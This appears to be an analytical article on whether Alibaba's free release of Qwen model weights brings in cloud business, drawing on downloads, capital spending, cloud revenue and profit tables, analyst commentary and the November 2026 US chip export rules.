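The American company Airbnb is the most often mentioned adopter of Qwen. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen, which he called fast and cheap. He did not say where Airbnb ran the model, so Alibaba may have earned no computing revenue from it. Hugging Face's March report also mentions Airbnb, but only as a company that has become more involved with open models.

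AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme, built a version of SEA-LION, its model family for Southeast Asian languages, on Qwen in 2025. It publishes the weights, so users can run the model wherever they like. Alibaba might still benefit, because it sells Qwen through its cloud to businesses in Southeast Asia, and a model that handles Thai or Indonesian well makes Qwen more useful there. But that benefit is indirect, and the model would appear in a count of derivatives as one upload.

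DeepSeek, a competitor of Alibaba, has also used Qwen's free weights to produce a popular model under its own name. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the most downloaded models on Lambert and Brand's lists, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1. It had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, more than Alibaba's own instruction-following Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

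Strong evidence supports much of the first step in Alibaba's argument. Developers adapt Qwen more than any other family, and researchers who want an open model choose it about half the time. Much of this must be due to the free weights, because nobody outside Alibaba could have made and shared these derivatives without them. The case is weaker for hosted use, where openness matters less to the customer and Qwen has not had the same lead. Qwen's lead in derivatives also may not last, since Llama's share fell by three quarters in eighteen months.

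To show the second step, Alibaba would have to link people who first used the free weights to later purchases from its cloud, which download and derivative counts can't do. The counts don't give a useful upper limit on the number of customers either, since one user can account for thousands of downloads or serve thousands of other people from a single copy. The strategy might be very profitable if just a few hundred large companies came to Alibaba Cloud because of Qwen, and the download count would hardly change.

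## Cloud revenue, spending and how analysts read them

In February 2025 Alibaba pledged to spend more than 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. That is more than it had spent on them in the previous ten, according to 饶. Its cloud revenue grew by 13% in the quarter before the pledge and by 53% in the September quarter of 2026. So Alibaba has found buyers for much new computing capacity, but its accounts don't show how many of them came because of Qwen's free weights.

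### How much of the pledge Alibaba has spent

Alibaba reports capital expenditure, its spending on lasting assets such as data centres, servers and chips, for the whole group. In the year to March 2026, it spent about 123 billion yuan. This figure is calculated from Alibaba's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results*, which shows that operations brought in 76.2 billion yuan of cash and that the group was 46.6 billion short after capital expenditure. It then spent 67.7 billion in the June quarter and 50.5 billion in the September quarter, bringing the total since April 2025 to about 241 billion.

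Management seems to measure the pledge the same way. On the August 2026 earnings call, it said spending under the plan had reached 190 billion yuan by the end of June, according to Statementdog's transcript, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. That is almost exactly the group's total capital expenditure from April 2025 to June 2026.

If so, the running total is only a loose guide to spending on AI. It includes Alibaba's purchases for its shops and warehouses, and it may leave out capacity that partners pay for, since management also talked about building data centres jointly. Higher spending also doesn't always buy more computing. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) attributes that quarter's 75% rise in spending partly to more expensive chip components, along with the timing of deliveries and extra processors for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with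 little supervision.

On this count, Alibaba has spent 63% of the planned 380 billion in half the time, and at the September quarter's pace it would spend the rest by about June 2027. Management had suggested in November 2025 that the 380 billion might be "on the low side", according to MarketBeat (2025).

Alibaba has been spending more cash than it generates. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was negative by about 96 billion yuan over the first nine months of 2026. Spending on AI, food delivery subsidies and advertising for the Qwen app all contributed. The shortfall makes Tsai's remark that e-commerce funds the AI effort seem a little too optimistic. In August Alibaba also sold about HK$80 billion of new shares to pay for AI, as 凤凰网财经's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026) reports. The company is in no danger of running out of cash, since it had 488 billion yuan in cash and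 other liquid investments at the end of September.

### Cloud growth since the pledge

| Quarter | Cloud revenue (billion yuan) | Growth on a year earlier | AI-related product revenue (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 30.1 | 18% | – |
| June 2025 | 33.4 | 26% | – |
| September 2025 | 39.8 | 34% | – |
| December 2025 | 43.3 | 36% | – |
| March 2026 | 41.6 | 38% | 9.0 |
| June 2026 | 48.4 | 45% | 12.4 |
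| September 2026 | 61.0 | 53% | 17.9 |

Alibaba changed its reporting segments in the June quarter of 2026. It combined the cloud business with T-Head, its chip designer, and moved the model laboratories, the Qwen app and the QwenWork office assistant into a new segment called AI Labs and Applications. It also restated the year-earlier figures, so the last two growth rates use the same segment definitions for both years.

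Some of this revenue comes from Alibaba's own businesses, which a free model could not have drawn in as customers. Alibaba said that AI-related products made up 35% of external revenue in the June quarter, which puts external revenue at about 35 billion yuan and revenue from its own businesses at about 13 billion. External revenue has lately grown faster than the total. It grew 64% in the September quarter, when it was probably about 45 billion yuan. What Alibaba calls recurring external revenue, which leaves out sales of computing equipment, grew 67% (程 (2026), in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*), so a few large hardware deals don't explain the acceleration.

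AI-related product revenue more than doubled in the year to the September quarter, so it must have added at least 9 billion yuan. Total cloud revenue rose by about 21 billion. A large part of the growth may therefore have come from products that Alibaba doesn't label as AI, such as storage, databases and ordinary processors. Wu says AI agents increase demand for those too. That is plausible and would support Tsai's point that customers who come for AI also buy other products, but the split between AI and other revenue doesn't show why customers bought them.

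### Rented chips and hosted models

The Financial Times reported in April 2026 that Alibaba earned most of its AI cloud revenue by renting out chips and little of it from hosted models. Customers who rent chips may be training something unrelated to Qwen, unlike those who pay by the token to use it, so rental revenue is weaker evidence that the free weights bring in cloud business.

Alibaba has since released figures that show hosted models growing quickly, stated as annual run rates, which project recent revenue over a full year. According to Barchart, management said in May 2026 that the run rate was more than 8 billion yuan for Bailian, the hosted-model platform, and about 36 billion for all AI-related products. By August the run rate for "model and application services" had passed 16 billion, and Wu was aiming for 30 billion by the end of the year.

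The August figure is 32% of the June quarter's annualised AI revenue and 22% of the September quarter's, so hosted models probably brought in between a fifth and a third of AI revenue. The share may be lower, because the August figure also covers some software. The newspaper's "most" still looks right, but its "little" is out of date. The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth* reports that management expects hosted models to become the cloud unit's largest product.

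Alibaba also hosts models other than Qwen. According to Statementdog's summary of the August call, management said that Alibaba's own models bring in most of the hosted-model revenue, other developers' models bring in a fair amount, and the two earn similar margins. Wu said on the same call that Kimi K3, from Alibaba's competitor Moonshot, was already serving outside customers on Alibaba's newest chips. Alibaba can therefore make money from other developers' open models, as rival clouds do. That helps its cloud business but doesn't show that it needs to publish models of its own.

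The "own models" share also includes closed models. In its March quarter results, Alibaba reported that the number of customers on the platform had grown eightfold in a year. The Qwen model it highlighted was Qwen3.6-Plus, whose weights it had not released.

### Other reasons for the growth

Some of Alibaba's AI customers are AI developers that need chips for training and inference. According to 饶, Alibaba named them as a source of growth in the September quarter, alongside carmakers, internet companies, robotics firms, banks and biotechnology firms. A developer that trains its own model has no obvious need for Qwen. Some of these developers may have started from Qwen's weights, as many smaller ones do, but Alibaba hasn't said how many.

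Higher prices have also helped. Toby Xu, the finance chief, credited the June quarter's better margin partly to "stronger pricing power" while supply was tight, and management expects to charge existing customers more when they renew their contracts. Alibaba doesn't separate the effects of higher prices and higher volumes, so some of the 53% growth may come from charging more for the same computing.

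The chip shortage makes cloud growth a poor measure of how much demand the free weights create. Management said in August that chips bought in 2018 were still running at full capacity and that the industry expected the shortage to last until at least 2030. If the customers attracted by the free weights left, others waiting for capacity would take most of their places, so the growth figures would be much the same whether the weights created a lot of demand or very little.

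The timing also doesn't suggest that open weights drive hosted sales. The run rate of hosted models roughly doubled between May and August 2026, almost entirely within the sixteen weeks when Alibaba released no open Qwen weights. Hosted sales therefore didn't need a steady supply of new open models to double, but earlier ones may still have contributed, because they remained free to download and a large company can take months to move from trying a model to signing a contract.

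Comparing Alibaba with other Chinese clouds would help test its argument, ideally by setting those that publish their best models against those that don't. Market share allows a rough comparison. Omdia put Alibaba's share of China's AI cloud market at 38.1% for the whole of 2025, up from 35.8% for the first half, according to Alibaba's June quarter announcement. Assuming Omdia counted both in the same way, Alibaba gained on its competitors in a year when it was publishing most of its models. That would be expected if its argument is right, but Alibaba was also buying chips on an enormous scale, which would have raised its share with or without open weights.

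### Cloud profit and the cost of Qwen

The third step of the argument is that cloud profit repays the cost of the models. Alibaba's preferred measure of operating profit is adjusted EBITA, which excludes interest, tax, amortisation and certain other items. On that measure, the cloud business earned 8.8 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026, a margin of 14.5%, while AI Labs and Applications lost 10.5 billion yuan.

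| Quarter | Cloud adjusted EBITA (billion yuan) | AI Labs and Applications (billion yuan) | Sum (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 4.0 | −3.4 | +0.6 |
| June 2026 | 5.6 | −13.9 | −8.2 |
| September 2026 | 8.8 | −10.5 | −1.7 |

The two segments' combined result improved by about 6.6 billion yuan in three months, and roughly half of that came from higher cloud profit. It is still worse than a year earlier, when it was slightly positive.

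The 10.5 billion covers more than open weights. It also pays for closed models such as Qwen4-Max, for QwenWork, and for serving the Qwen app's free users. Alibaba attributed the larger loss to investment in AI and the app's inference costs, and most of that spending would remain even if it released no more open-weights models.

A rough calculation shows why it helps to separate the decision to publish from the cost of Qwen as a whole. Suppose the free weights account for a tenth of external cloud revenue, or about 4.5 billion yuan a quarter. At the cloud's average margin they would earn about 650 million. That could be an excellent return on publishing files Alibaba already has, provided it exceeded the profit lost when paying customers left. It would also cover only about 6% of the segment's loss. (The tenth is invented. Alibaba has published nothing from which to estimate the real share.)

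More of the recent spending will also count against cloud profit. Adjusted EBITA subtracts depreciation, which spreads the price of a server over its working life, and Xu puts that life at five years. Alibaba spent 118 billion yuan on capital goods in the June and September quarters of 2026. If all of it went on servers, depreciation would add about 5.9 billion yuan a quarter to costs once they were running, though the servers would also bring in revenue.

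The three-year payback that management expects on chips determines how fast Alibaba can grow without outside cash. If servers worth 300 billion yuan earn back their price in three years, they bring in 100 billion yuan a year, enough to buy a third more. This is why management said in August that growth below 33% would already make cash flow positive. If the payback were two and a half years, the limit would rise to 40%. However, management bases the three years on gross margin, which excludes the cost of developing Qwen, so servers could earn back their price on schedule without bringing in enough to cover that cost too.

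### What analysts credit

Most analysts have liked the cloud results and worried about the rest of the group. UBS reported strong cloud growth after the November 2026 results. Group adjusted EBITA was 16% above the market's forecast, but adjusted net profit was 19.9 billion yuan, well below the expected 26 billion (中金在线's *瑞银：阿里巴巴-W(09988)云业务增长强劲 经调整EBITA胜预期* (2026)). UBS suspected that a one-off tax charge caused the shortfall.

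Mizuho, a Japanese bank, raised its target for Alibaba's American shares from $200 to $205 on the day of the results. According to 凤凰网财经, the bank expected new American export rules to slow the cloud business, but saw this as a delay that didn't change the case for investing. It thought scarce computing power might even support prices and margins. The shares closed that night at $83.31, far below Mizuho's target and about 43% down on the year.

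The research firm Morningstar had been cautious a year earlier. After the September quarter of 2025, it noted that Alibaba was promising "high" cloud growth instead of "accelerating" growth, and it cut its profit forecasts through March 2028 by 5% to 7%. It left its longer-term estimates mostly unchanged and thought the shares were undervalued. Cloud growth then accelerated in every quarter that followed. In a later note, *Alibaba Earnings*, Morningstar blamed another profit miss on investment and remained positive about the long term.

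CIW's *Alibaba's AI cloud hits US$5B run rate* is more sceptical about the March quarter of 2026. It contrasts the growth in AI revenue with an adjusted net profit of 86 million yuan, down from 29.8 billion a year before, and describes Alibaba as making expensive bets on AI and cloud, fast delivery, and gaining users for the Qwen app, all at the same time. The worry is fair, though the cloud business was profitable that quarter and the delivery business caused a good part of the fall in profit.

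None of these analysts cites open weights as a reason for the growth. UBS and Mizuho discuss demand and the supply of computing, and Morningstar and CIW discuss the cost of investment. When Duncan Clark of BDA compared Alibaba's direction to Google's in April, he was referring to closed models. Analysts could be overlooking something that doesn't appear in quarterly accounts, but an investor relying on them would have little reason to think the free models mattered.

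On the August earnings call, a week after Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max, Wu said he believed that wide use of the company's open models "drives greater demand for our cloud computing services", according to Statementdog. He gave totals for downloads and derivative models but not for customers. In that day's written results, he credited the company's position to its "full-stack AI strategy". Alibaba attributed the quarter's cloud growth to more customers adopting AI-related products.

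### The November 2026 outlook

On 16 November 2026, three days before Alibaba's results, the US Commerce Department published new rules on advanced AI chips. According to 凤凰网财经, any data centre worldwide that might supply computing to companies from China or other restricted countries must apply for a licence to obtain the chips, and those already supplying it have 90 days to get one.

Wu told investors that the rules would affect next year's products and services. He expected cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% in 2027 and by more than 50% again in 2028. Alibaba might also lower its overall investment plan and its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of computing capacity, measured by the electricity its data centres could draw. In August management had promised faster growth in the coming quarters. Growth did speed up in the September quarter, but the supply of chips may now prevent Alibaba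 from sustaining that.

Even if Alibaba trims the plan, the heaviest spending will come in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Wu expects group cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. Under the payback rule, he would need less time if growth fell to the bottom of his range, so he presumably intends to buy ahead of the recovery. Much depends on T-Head, whose next chips should reach mass production during 2027 and 2028.

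Wu kept the target of more than $100 billion in external cloud revenue by 2030, with a 20% margin. Alibaba would need to grow by roughly 40% a year from the September quarter's annualized level of about $27 billion, which is ambitious but less far-fetched than it was a year ago. Meeting the target would bring in about $20 billion in annual profit, about three times what AI Labs and Applications now loses in a year. If those losses didn't grow much, the cloud business would comfortably pay for Qwen.

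The export rules may also make it a little harder for Alibaba to turn Qwen's foreign users into cloud customers. A company in Europe can download the weights and run them on an American cloud with the newest chips, but Alibaba may need a licence to offer it the same chips.
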